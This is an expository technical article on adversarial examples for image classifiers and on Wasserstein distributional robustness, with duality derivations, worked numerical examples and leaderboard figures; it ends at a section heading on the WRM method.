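# Adversarial examples from Wasserstein duality: Unified Distributional Robustness and attacks that share one budget across a sample

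## Adversarial examples, projected gradient descent and Wasserstein distance

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon. Researchers use adversarial examples to measure how fragile a model is, and also train models on them in the hope of making the models less fragile.

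Almost all the standard methods treat each input separately and give every image the same allowance of change. A smaller line of work limits the sample as a whole. The average movement, measured by Wasserstein distance, must stay within a budget, so some images may move a long way and others not at all. In *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) built a training method on this second idea, called Unified Distributional Robustness (UDR). They argued that probing a classifier one data point at a time misses something that the whole distribution could supply.

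### Classifiers and input gradients

A classifier takes an input $x$, here an image represented as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes a score, called a logit, for each of $K$ classes. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If $y$ is the correct label, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, which is close to zero when the model assigns nearly all its probability to the correct class and grows without limit as $p_y$ falls towards zero. An attacker wants the classifier to make an error, but an error count jumps from 0 to 1 and so has no useful gradient. Attackers therefore usually use cross-entropy as a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss.

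Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ by following the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$. To attack, one holds $\theta$ fixed and differentiates with respect to the image. This input gradient, $\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$, has one entry per pixel: the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel's value went up a little. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out for cross-entropy:

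$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p_k-\mathbf 1\{k=y\}\big)\,\nabla_x z_k ,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{k=y\}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. A step along this gradient lowers the score of the true class and raises the scores of its rivals, the likeliest rivals most. The formula also contains a trap. When the model is extremely confident, $p_y$ is nearly 1, every term nearly vanishes, and rounding can make the computed gradient exactly zero. The attack then stalls on a model that may not be robust at all. Croce and Hein found a classifier of this kind and divided its logits by a constant, which changes none of its decisions; gradient attacks that had failed against it began to work.

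### FGSM and PGD

A change usually counts as slight if the new input stays within a norm ball, the set $B_\epsilon(x)=\{x' : \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon\}$ of all inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of the original. Most work on images uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, under which the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is $\epsilon = 8/255$, or eight brightness levels out of 255.

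The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues makes an adversarial example in one step. Near $x$ the loss is roughly linear, so a small change $\delta$ raises it by about $\nabla_x L\cdot\delta$, a sum with one term per pixel. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit each pixel may move by $\epsilon$ whatever the others do, so the best choice is to move every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient entry:

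$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The predicted gain is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. That sum can grow with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, so changes too small to see can add up to a large increase in the loss. On MNIST's handwritten digits, with a large $\epsilon$ of 0.25, this single step raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%.

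Real networks are only roughly linear, and a step of full length can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

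Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ maps any point outside the ball to the nearest point in it. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, this clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Croce and Hein later showed that this conjecture overrated PGD as it was commonly run, because the loss often levels off early with a fixed step size, and a version that adapts its step size does better.

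Now take a sample of $n$ images and attack all of them. The joint problem is to maximise $\sum_i L(\theta,x_i',y_i)$ subject to $\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert\le\epsilon$ for every $i$. Differentiate the sum with respect to $x_i'$ and only the $i$-th term survives. The constraints separate in the same way, one ball per image, so the projection of image $i$ needs nothing but image $i$. The joint attack is therefore $n$ unrelated attacks, and anyone could delete or replace the other $n-1$ images without altering a single pixel of the result for the one that remains. (Batch-normalisation layers are an exception, since during training they rescale each image by averages over its batch.)

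PGD is local in the sense that one image's perturbation does not depend directly on how the attack affects the other images in the sample. There is still an indirect dependence on the dataset, because the parameters $\theta$ used to compute every input gradient come from training on thousands of images.

### Adversarial training

A model that has trained only on clean images usually has no resistance to PGD. Adversarial training makes fresh adversarial examples against the current parameters and trains on those. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

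$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the examples it produces. The two alternate batch by batch. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the compute for an iteration with the common ten-step attack at nine times that of a regular iteration.

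Two variants come up constantly as baselines. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, keeps the cross-entropy on the clean image and adds a penalty for any disagreement between the model's predictions on the clean and perturbed versions:

$$\mathrm{CE}(h_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(h_\theta(x'),h_\theta(x)\big).$$

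Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such vectors differ, and $\beta$ controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on the penalty from 0.1 to 5 for a small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Their pseudocode runs the attack on the images of a batch "in parallel", which is possible only because no image's update depends on another's.

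Zou, Wang and colleagues observe in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* that the term "adversarial example" makes sense only for an image that the model classified correctly before it was perturbed. Their method, MART, multiplies the KL penalty by $1-[h_\theta(x)]_y$, the total probability that the model assigns to the wrong classes, so the penalty has more weight on images where this probability is high. MART also replaces plain cross-entropy with a version that penalises the most probable wrong class.

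### Robust accuracy in 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Weak attacks overstate it, and for years many attacks were weak. To fix this, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, an ensemble of two self-tuning versions of PGD and two attacks of a different kind, one of which uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. They re-evaluated more than 50 published models, and nearly all had lower robust accuracy than originally reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points.

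RobustBench is a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. Its CIFAR-10 figures for $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255 stood as follows in April 2026.

| Training method | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
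| MART, with extra data | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.50% | 56.29% |
| Top entry (2024) | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The top entry is Bartoldson and colleagues' model, trained on 300 million synthetic images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calls MeanSparse the most robust model. MeanSparse adds an operator to the same network and reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack. A stronger attack, which approximates the gradient through the added operator, cuts this to 73.10%, so the lower figure is more reliable. Small networks score much lower. A fast training method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reached 50.45% with a ResNet-18.

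Accuracy on attacked images may not be able to rise much above 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws that level off near there, and in a small study they found that people also misjudge about a tenth of the attacked images, because the perturbation has changed what the picture looks like. Robust models are also less accurate on clean images, by an average of 7.6 percentage points when Bunzel compared 96 of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in this category with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture.

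All of these numbers are for attacks that can change each test image by at most 8/255. The leaderboard does not report a model's accuracy when an attacker can share the budget unevenly across images.

### Wasserstein distance

Treating a sample as a distribution makes it possible to limit changes to the whole sample at once. The empirical distribution $\hat P$ of $n$ labelled images puts weight $1/n$ on each pair $(x_i,y_i)$. An attack turns it into another distribution, $Q$. A coupling of $\hat P$ and $Q$ specifies how much weight moves from each point of $\hat P$ to each point of $Q$. The total weight leaving each point must equal its weight under $\hat P$, and the total arriving at each point must equal its weight under $Q$. A coupling may split an image's weight among several points.

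Each journey has a cost. The attacker may change pictures but not their correct labels, so Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, set

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\lVert x-x'\rVert+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\}.$$

Any plan that changes a label on the way is infinitely expensive. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is the cost of the cheapest plan, where cost means the average $p$-th power of the distance moved, followed by a $p$-th root:

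$$W_p(\hat P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

with $\pi$ ranging over all couplings. The root puts the answer back into units of distance. Some papers, Bui and colleagues' among them, omit it and limit the average cost directly, so the same $\epsilon$ can stand for different amounts of movement from one paper to the next.

For example, suppose each "image" is a single number, and the sample holds a cat at 0 and a dog at 10. If we swap them, the cat is at 10 and the dog is at 0. Without labels, the distance between the original and swapped samples would be zero, because the same positions are occupied. With labels, the cat and the dog must each travel 10, so $W_p = 10$ for every $p$.

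Suppose a classifier answers "cat" below 3 and "dog" from 3 upwards, and an attacker moves the cat to 3 and leaves the dog alone. The model is now wrong on half the sample. The average distance moved is $W_1=1.5$, and $W_2=\sqrt{(9+0)/2}\approx 2.12$, so the attack is within a budget of 2.5 under either distance. A pointwise attacker, who can move each point by at most 2.5, can't cause any errors, because the cat would have to move 3 and the dog more than 7 to be misclassified.

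The pointwise attack is the limiting case $p=\infty$, where the largest movement replaces the average. $W_\infty(\hat P,Q)\le\epsilon$ means that some plan keeps all labels and moves no weight further than $\epsilon$. Under such a plan the weight that starts at $x_i$ ends up inside $B_\epsilon(x_i)$, where the loss cannot exceed its maximum over that ball. Sending each image to its own worst point achieves all of these maxima together. Hence

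$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(\hat P,Q)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x_i)}L(\theta,x',y_i),$$

which is the inner problem of adversarial training again. Bai and colleagues describe this case as a "uniform bound" on the perturbation of each input. The word is unfortunately close to the "unified" in Unified Distributional Robustness, which refers to something else: one framework that covers PGD adversarial training, TRADES and MART together. UDR's perturbations are not uniform in size, and the freedom to make them unequal is much of the point.

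When $p$ is finite, the attacker can move some images by more than $\epsilon$ and can still use every pointwise attack. If every image moves by at most $\epsilon$, the average $p$-th power of the distances is at most $\epsilon^p$, so the attack stays inside the Wasserstein ball of radius $\epsilon$. Bai and colleagues credit Staib and Jegelka (2017) with the observation that the distributional threat is strictly stronger than the pointwise one. An attacker can move images near the decision boundary just far enough to cross it and use the rest of the budget on images further away.

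How much stronger the shared-budget attack is depends heavily on $p$. An attack that moves only one of the $n$ images can move it by up to $n^{1/p}\epsilon$. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and $p=2$, that is a hundred times the pointwise limit, which at $\epsilon=8/255$ is more than the full range from black to white. At this $\epsilon$, the attack can change only nine images by the full range when $p=2$, but 313 when $p=1$. Robust accuracies at the same $\epsilon$ but different $p$ are therefore not comparable.

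With a shared budget, the attacker can no longer perturb each image independently, as PGD does. Movement used on one image is unavailable for the rest, so the best perturbation of the cat depends on how much movement the dog would need. In its exact form, the attack is a search over every distribution in the ball, a far larger problem than $n$ small ones. Bai and colleagues make it tractable with a first-order approximation for small budgets. UDR uses duality, which reduces the link between the images to a single number, the penalty $\lambda$ per unit of movement.

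## How duality replaces a search over distributions with one shared price

An attacker who may move a whole sample by $\epsilon$ in Wasserstein distance wants the value of

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(\hat P,Q)\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

Optimisation theory calls this the primal problem. Its unknown is an entire distribution $Q$, which may put weight anywhere in image space. The dual problem has a single unknown, a number $\lambda\ge0$:

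$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Big\{\lambda\,\epsilon^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\sup_{x'}\big[L(\theta,x',y_i)-\lambda\lVert x'-x_i\rVert^p\big]\Big\}.$$

Under mild conditions the two problems have the same value. The number $\lambda$ works as a price on moving images. For each image, the attacker looks for the perturbation that maximizes the loss minus $\lambda d^p$, where $d$ is the distance the image moves. The budget appears as $\epsilon^p$ because $W_p\le\epsilon$ means that the average of $d^p$ is at most $\epsilon^p$. Papers that leave out the $p$-th root write $\epsilon$ there instead.

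### Deriving the dual for a finite sample

Every image must send out exactly its own weight, $1/n$. A transport plan therefore amounts to choosing, for each $i$, a probability distribution $\pi_i$ over the places where image $i$ can end up. Labels stay as they are, since changing one costs infinitely much. A distribution $Q$ lies in the Wasserstein ball exactly when some plan leading to it has an average cost of at most $\epsilon^p$, so the attacker may as well choose the plan directly:

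$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\big[L(\theta,x',y_i)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\big[\lVert x'-x_i\rVert^p\big]\le\epsilon^p .$$

Duality works here because the objective and the constraint are both averages, so both are linear in the probabilities that make up the attacker's plan. This linearity holds even though a neural network's loss is a non-concave function of the pixels, and for such functions Lagrange multipliers usually give only a bound.

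Now attach a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ to the constraint and add the unspent budget, priced at $\lambda$, to the objective:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}[L]+\lambda\Big(\epsilon^p-\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\big[\lVert x'-x_i\rVert^p\big]\Big)=\lambda\epsilon^p+\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\big[L-\lambda\lVert x'-x_i\rVert^p\big].$$

For any plan within the budget, the added term is at least zero, so the whole expression is at least the expected loss. On the right-hand side, each expectation is at most the largest value of the quantity inside it. Write $\phi_\lambda(i)$ for that largest value, $\sup_{x'}[L(\theta,x',y_i)-\lambda\lVert x'-x_i\rVert^p]$. Then every plan within the budget has an expected loss of at most

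$$h(\lambda)=\lambda\epsilon^p+\frac1n\sum_i\phi_\lambda(i).$$

This is weak duality: any price at all gives an upper bound on the damage, and the dual problem looks for the tightest one.

To show that the tightest bound is exact, Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, build an attack that reaches it. The idea is easiest to see when the loss is continuous and pixel values are bounded, so that every search has a best answer. For a fixed destination $x'$, the quantity $L-\lambda\lVert x'-x_i\rVert^p$ is a straight line in $\lambda$ whose slope is minus the cost of going there. $\phi_\lambda(i)$ is the highest of these lines, so $h$ is convex, and its slope at $\lambda$ is

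$$\epsilon^p-\text{(average cost of the perturbations that are best at price }\lambda).$$

If the attacker exceeds the budget at the current price, the slope is negative and the minimum lies at a higher price. If the attacker uses less than the budget, the minimum lies at a lower price.

Suppose $h$ has its minimum at some $\lambda^*>0$. Then either the best perturbations have an average transport cost of exactly $\epsilon^p$, or $h$ has a kink at $\lambda^*$. At a kink, some images have several equally good destinations. Choosing the lowest-cost destination for every image gives an average below $\epsilon^p$, and choosing the highest-cost one gives an average above it, so the attacker can mix the two choices to make the average exactly $\epsilon^p$. In either case, the loss at each chosen destination equals $\phi_{\lambda^*}(i)$ plus $\lambda^*$ times the transport cost. The expected loss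 is therefore $\lambda^*\epsilon^p+\frac1n\sum_i\phi_{\lambda^*}(i)$, which equals the upper bound $h(\lambda^*)$. If the minimum is at $\lambda^*=0$, the budget is large enough to move every image to its worst possible point, and the bound is again exact.

The theorem holds for a starting distribution on any complete, separable metric space, not just for finite samples of images. Blanchet and Murthy (2016) proved this in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, a few days before Gao and Kleywegt made their version public. Their proof requires the cost to be lower semicontinuous and to be zero only when a point doesn't move. The loss must have a finite average on the original data and be upper semicontinuous, which means it may jump upwards at a point but never downwards. Cross-entropy qualifies because it is continuous. The error count qualifies if inputs exactly on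 the decision boundary count as errors. Gao and Kleywegt restrict the cost to the $p$-th power of a distance, for any $p\ge1$, and add a condition on how fast the loss may grow.

### One search per image

For a fixed $\lambda$, the sum in the dual splits into $n$ separate searches, one per image. The search for image $i$ depends only on $x_i$, $y_i$, the model's parameters and $\lambda$. Deleting the other $n-1$ images would not affect a pointwise attack on image $i$. Here it matters only if it changes the optimal price $\lambda^*$ or breaks a tie at a kink.

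*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for both finite and infinite $p$. The formula for finite $p$ minimises over one multiplier, while the formula for $p=\infty$ has no such minimisation and instead puts a hard limit on each input. Writing the pointwise attack with multipliers would require a separate one for each image, because each image has its own constraint.

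As the price falls from very high to zero, the best perturbed version of image $i$ moves through a family of images that depends only on $x_i$, $y_i$ and the model. Gao and Kleywegt show that its distance from $x_i$ never shrinks as the price falls. The other images affect image $i$ only through the shared price, which determines where in this family the attack stops.

The best perturbation of an image at a given price is also a worst case for some pointwise attack. Let $x^*$ be the best perturbation of $x_i$ at price $\lambda$, and let $r$ be its distance from $x_i$. Any other image within distance $r$ of $x_i$ incurs no larger a penalty than $x^*$, so if it had a higher loss, it would have been the better choice. Therefore $x^*$ has the highest loss in the ball of radius $r$ around $x_i$. The exact distributional attack is thus a set of pointwise attacks with unequal radii set by the shared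 price. For the exact solution, Bui and colleagues' case for global information must therefore rest on the benefit of choosing those radii well.

Raising the budget $\epsilon^p$ by a small amount raises the worst-case loss by about the price $\lambda^*$ times that amount. When the loss is smooth, the last unit of budget spent on each image that has moved part of the way adds the same amount of loss. Otherwise, the attacker could increase the total loss by shifting budget from one image to another, which a pointwise attacker cannot do.

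Even with duality, each of the $n$ searches is hard because it maximises a non-concave function over pixels. In practice this means using gradient ascent, which is not guaranteed to find the best point. A poor search returns too small a value for $\phi_\lambda(i)$, so the computed $h(\lambda)$ may no longer be an upper bound on the true worst case.

### The worst-case distribution

At a kink, an image may have two equally good destinations, and the attacker may need to send part of its weight to each. Gao and Kleywegt proved that splitting one image is always enough. If every image starts at its nearer destination, the attack is under budget. As the images switch to their farther destinations one at a time, the average $p$th power of the distance moved rises and passes $\epsilon^p$ during one of the switches. Splitting that image between its two destinations in the right proportion uses the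 budget exactly. So whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one with at most $n+1$ points, because $n-1$ images have one destination each and the remaining image has at most two.

An attacker cannot move an eighth of an image, but can move the whole image with probability one eighth. Blanchet and Murthy construct the split this way, using a biased coin to decide whether the image moves. In a large sample, the result of the toss hardly changes the average loss, because one image contributes only $1/n$ of it. Gao and Kleywegt also show that an attacker can get close to the optimum by replacing each image with $K$ equal copies and moving each copy whole. The gap is at most a constant divided by $nK$ when the loss does not vary too sharply and $\lambda^*$ is above the lowest price at which the dual is finite.

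### Four points worked in full

Suppose four correctly classified points, each with weight 1/4, lie at distances 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 from the nearest input that the model would get wrong. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $\epsilon=1$.

A pointwise attacker can move each point by at most 1. That is enough to cause misclassification of the points at 0.5 and 1 but not the other two, so the error rate is 0.5.

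At $p=1$ the average distance moved can be at most 1, so the total over the four points can be at most 4. Each error counts the same, so the attacker moves the nearest points first. The three nearest points require distances of 0.5, 1 and 2, which total 3.5. The remaining 0.5 is enough to move an eighth of the mass of the point at distance 4. The error is $(1+1+1+0.125)/4=0.78125$.

At $p=2$, the costs are the squared distances, 0.25, 1, 4 and 16, and the total budget is again 4. Moving the two nearest points uses 1.25. The remaining 2.75 is enough to move 0.6875 of the third point, so the error is $(1+1+0.6875)/4=0.671875$.

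| Distance to an error | Share moved, pointwise | Cost at $p=1$ | Share moved at $p=1$ | Cost at $p=2$ | Share moved at $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.6875 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.125 | 16 | 0 |
| **Error** | **0.5** | | **0.78125** | | **0.671875** |

The dual confirms these numbers without any reference to how the attacker divides the budget. Facing a price $\lambda$, a point at distance $d$ has two sensible options. It can stay, for a net gain of 0, or move just far enough to become an error, for a net gain of $1-\lambda d^p$. Hence $\phi_\lambda=\max(0,\,1-\lambda d^p)$. At $\lambda=1/4$ and $p=1$,

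$$h(\tfrac14)=\tfrac14+\tfrac14\,(0.875+0.75+0.5+0)=0.78125,$$

and at $\lambda=1/4$ and $p=2$,

$$h(\tfrac14)=\tfrac14+\tfrac14\,(0.9375+0.75+0+0)=0.671875.$$

By weak duality, each of these values is an upper bound on what any attack within the budget can achieve. The greedy attacks reach these bounds, so both are optimal. The slopes of $h$ confirm that its minimum is at $\lambda = 1/4$ in both problems, since the slope changes there from $-0.875$ to $0.125$ at $p=1$ and from $-0.3125$ to $0.6875$ at $p=2$. The two problems share this price only by coincidence. At $p=1$ it is a price per unit of distance, and a point at distance 4 breaks even; at $p=2$ it is a price per unit of squared distance, and the break-even distance is 2. In each problem, the attacker splits the point that breaks even.

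Splitting a point matters a good deal in a sample this small. If the attacker at $p=2$ could only move whole points, the budget would allow only two errors, and the distributional attack would do no better than the pointwise one.

If the furthest point is at distance 1.5 instead of 4, and $p$ is still 1, the attacker uses 0.5, 1 and 1.5 of the budget on the three nearest points. That leaves 1, enough to move half of the point at distance 2, where before the attacker moved all of it. The price rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Neither that point nor the classifier has changed, but the point now at 1.5 takes less of the budget to move, so the attacker moves it first. A pointwise attacker does not move the point at distance 2 in either case.

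### Error counts and the fractional knapsack

Buying the cheapest errors first is the standard solution to the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable goods and may take a fraction of an item. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, derived the connection from Blanchet and Murthy's dual. Let $d_i$ be the distance from point $i$ to misclassification and $v_i$ the weight that the attacker turns into errors. With cost equal to distance, the worst-case error is

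$$\max_v\;\sum_i v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i d_i v_i\le\epsilon,\qquad 0\le v_i\le \tfrac1n .$$

Points that the model already gets wrong have $d_i=0$ and go into the bag free.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright used this to determine which classifier withstands the attack best. When the budget is very small, the attacker uses all of it on the nearest correctly classified point, and the error rises by $\epsilon$ divided by that point's distance. With $\epsilon=0.1$ in the four-point example, the rise is $0.1/0.5=0.2$. Minimising the worst-case error therefore requires making the smallest distance as large as possible, and they proved that, for small enough budgets, it selects a maximum-margin classifier among those with the fewest errors on clean data. Minimising the pointwise error does not favour larger margins in this way. At $\epsilon=0.1$ the pointwise error is zero for any classifier that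 keeps all four points more than 0.1 from an error, so margins of 0.11 and 5 score equally well.

A larger budget lets the attacker reach more points, and this changes which classifier is best. The error can reach a fraction $\rho$ of the sample exactly when the budget is large enough to move the fraction $\rho$ of points nearest the boundary across it. The best classifier then maximises the average distance to the boundary over those points, which is called conditional value-at-risk in finance.

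Blanchet and Murthy's results also imply that the error-count attack moves every point whose cost is below $1/\lambda^*$ and no point whose cost is above it. If the probability that a point's cost is exactly $1/\lambda^*$ is zero, the worst-case error under the Wasserstein budget equals the ordinary pointwise error at a larger radius, $r^*=(1/\lambda^*)^{1/p}$. For a large test set, the distributional error is therefore a point on the curve of pointwise error against radius. It can be found by sorting the images by distance to misclassification and moving them in that order until the cost, averaged over the whole test set, reaches $\epsilon^p$. An attack gives only an upper bound on each distance, since a closer adversarial example may exist, so the resulting error is a lower bound.

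With this loss, the attacker learns only one common cut-off from the rest of the sample. With cross-entropy, the loss keeps rising after the image crosses the boundary, so the price also controls how far past the boundary the image goes.

### How much stronger the distributional attack is

A distributional attacker can always use the pointwise attack with the same $\epsilon$, so it does at least as much damage. Staib and Jegelka proved this for fixed model parameters and any $p$ from 1 to infinity in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*. When damage is measured by error counts and $p$ is finite, the distributional attack does strictly more damage whenever some image stays correctly classified under the pointwise attack but could be misclassified at a finite distance. The distributional attacker can use that image's share of the budget elsewhere,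 while the pointwise attacker gains nothing from it. In the four-point example at $p=1$, the pointwise attack needs only 1.5 of the 4 units available.

The result guarantees that a model whose loss stays below some level under the distributional attack also stays below it under the pointwise attack at the same $\epsilon$, but it doesn't guarantee the reverse. Staib and Jegelka add a reason to expect better results on unseen data. If the population lies within Wasserstein distance $\epsilon_1$ of the sample drawn from it, then training against a budget of $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$ bounds the loss on the population under pointwise attacks of size $\epsilon_2$. For images, this condition is hard to meet with a small $\epsilon_1$, because two different photographs of cats are usually much further apart than 8/255.

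They also show that forbidding splits barely lowers the maximum. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and no image moves more than $D$, then moving the images whole, under one limit on the average $p$-th power of their movements, comes within $LD/n$ of the true maximum. A training loop can handle the problem in this form. Staib and Jegelka considered replacing the limit with a price, noted that the problem then separates by example, and decided against it. No formula gives the price $\lambda$ that corresponds to a chosen $\epsilon$. With the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the penalty also depends only on the pixel that has changed most, so its gradient is usually zero everywhere else. They estimate that a search of $k$ steps would update only about $k$ pixels, although the true worst case changes them all.

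Their algorithm instead keeps a separate budget for every training image, all equal at first. At each step it draws a batch, pools the budgets of its images, and finds the joint perturbation within that pooled budget that most raises the batch's loss. It then sets each image's new budget to the distance that image moved. Budget can pass from one image to another only when both are in the same batch.

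As the theory predicts, raising $p$ from 2 to 7 on MNIST concentrated the budgets around 0.1, the common value that a pointwise attack would impose. The robustness results were less encouraging. Staib and Jegelka tested each model with iterated FGSM, a pointwise attack, and the most robust model was the one trained on that same attack. Their multi-step distributional method did about as well as plain one-step FGSM training. They suggest that the distributional search may have fallen short of the optimum, or that a model loses some pointwise robustness when it must also resist the stronger attacker. A pointwise test can't show which explanation is right, and it favours models trained on pointwise attacks.

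### Squared loss and infinite risk

The dual is useful only if its value is finite. Linear regression, where everything has a formula, shows how this can fail. The model predicts $\beta^\top x$ and the loss is the squared residual, $(\beta^\top x-y)^2$. Moving input $i$ a distance $t$ in the worst direction changes its residual $r_i$ by $t\lVert\beta\rVert_*$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the dual norm, the largest change in prediction per unit of distance. The search for input $i$ becomes

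$$\sup_{t\ge0}\;\big(|r_i|+t\lVert\beta\rVert_*\big)^2-\lambda t^p .$$

The loss grows like $t^2$ and the penalty like $t^p$. If $p<2$, the loss outgrows the penalty for every $\lambda$, so the supremum is always infinite, and so is the dual. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) exclude $p<2$ for this reason in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*.

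Duality still holds here, because the loss the attacker can cause is also unbounded. Take $p=1$, $\epsilon=1$, $\lVert\beta\rVert_*=1$ and a single data point that the model fits perfectly. The attacker moves a fraction $q$ of the data point's weight a distance $1/q$. The average distance is 1, which is within the budget, and the expected loss is $q\times(1/q)^2=1/q$. Moving a hundredth of the weight gives a loss of 100, moving a millionth gives a million, and there is no limit. Gao and Kleywegt prove more generally that if the loss grows faster than the $p$-th power of distance, the primal and dual are both infinite for any positive budget. The two can differ only when the budget is zero. The attacker then can't move anything, so the primal is the ordinary loss, but the dual may still be infinite.

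A loss that grows exactly as fast as the cost is a borderline case. Gao and Kleywegt give an example with $p=1$, a single data point at 0 and the loss $\max(0,\,x-a)$ for some $a>0$. The worst-case value is $\epsilon$, but no distribution attains it, because the attacker can always do better by moving less weight farther away.

At $p=2$ the regression problem has a neat answer, which Mehrabi and colleagues derive for a general data distribution and Stefansson and colleagues for a sample:

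$$\Big(\sqrt{R}+\epsilon\lVert\beta\rVert_*\Big)^2,\qquad R=\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2 .$$

At the optimal price, input $i$ moves a distance $t_i=\epsilon\,|r_i|/\sqrt R$, where $\sqrt R$ is the root-mean-square residual of the sample. Suppose two inputs have residuals 1 and 7, and $\epsilon=\lVert\beta\rVert_*=1$. Then $\sqrt R=5$ and the price is 6. The inputs move 0.2 and 1.4, and the worst-case loss is $(1.2^2+8.4^2)/2=36$. A pointwise attacker moves both by 1 and gets $(2^2+8^2)/2=34$. If the second residual were 1 instead of 7, the first input would move 1 instead of 0.2, even though nothing about it had changed. Its direction would stay the same, since that depends only on $\beta$ and the sign of its own residual.

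Stefansson and colleagues prove that for every $p \ge 2$, the worst case equals an adversarial regression in which each input has its own budget and a single limit covers all the budgets together. The equality is exact, and no points are split. As $p$ goes to infinity, the budgets become equal and the problem becomes ordinary pointwise adversarial regression.

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a continuous loss has a finite worst case for every $p\ge1$. How far an image moves still depends on the balance between loss and transport cost. Where the loss rises roughly linearly with slope $g$ and the cost equals distance, the image doesn't move if $g<\lambda$, and moves as far as the linear rise continues if $g>\lambda$. If the cost is squared distance, the image moves $g/(2\lambda)$, so a steeper slope moves it further. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial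 Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) typically uses squared distance, with $\lambda$ fixed in advance.

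## Fixing the price in advance: the WRM method

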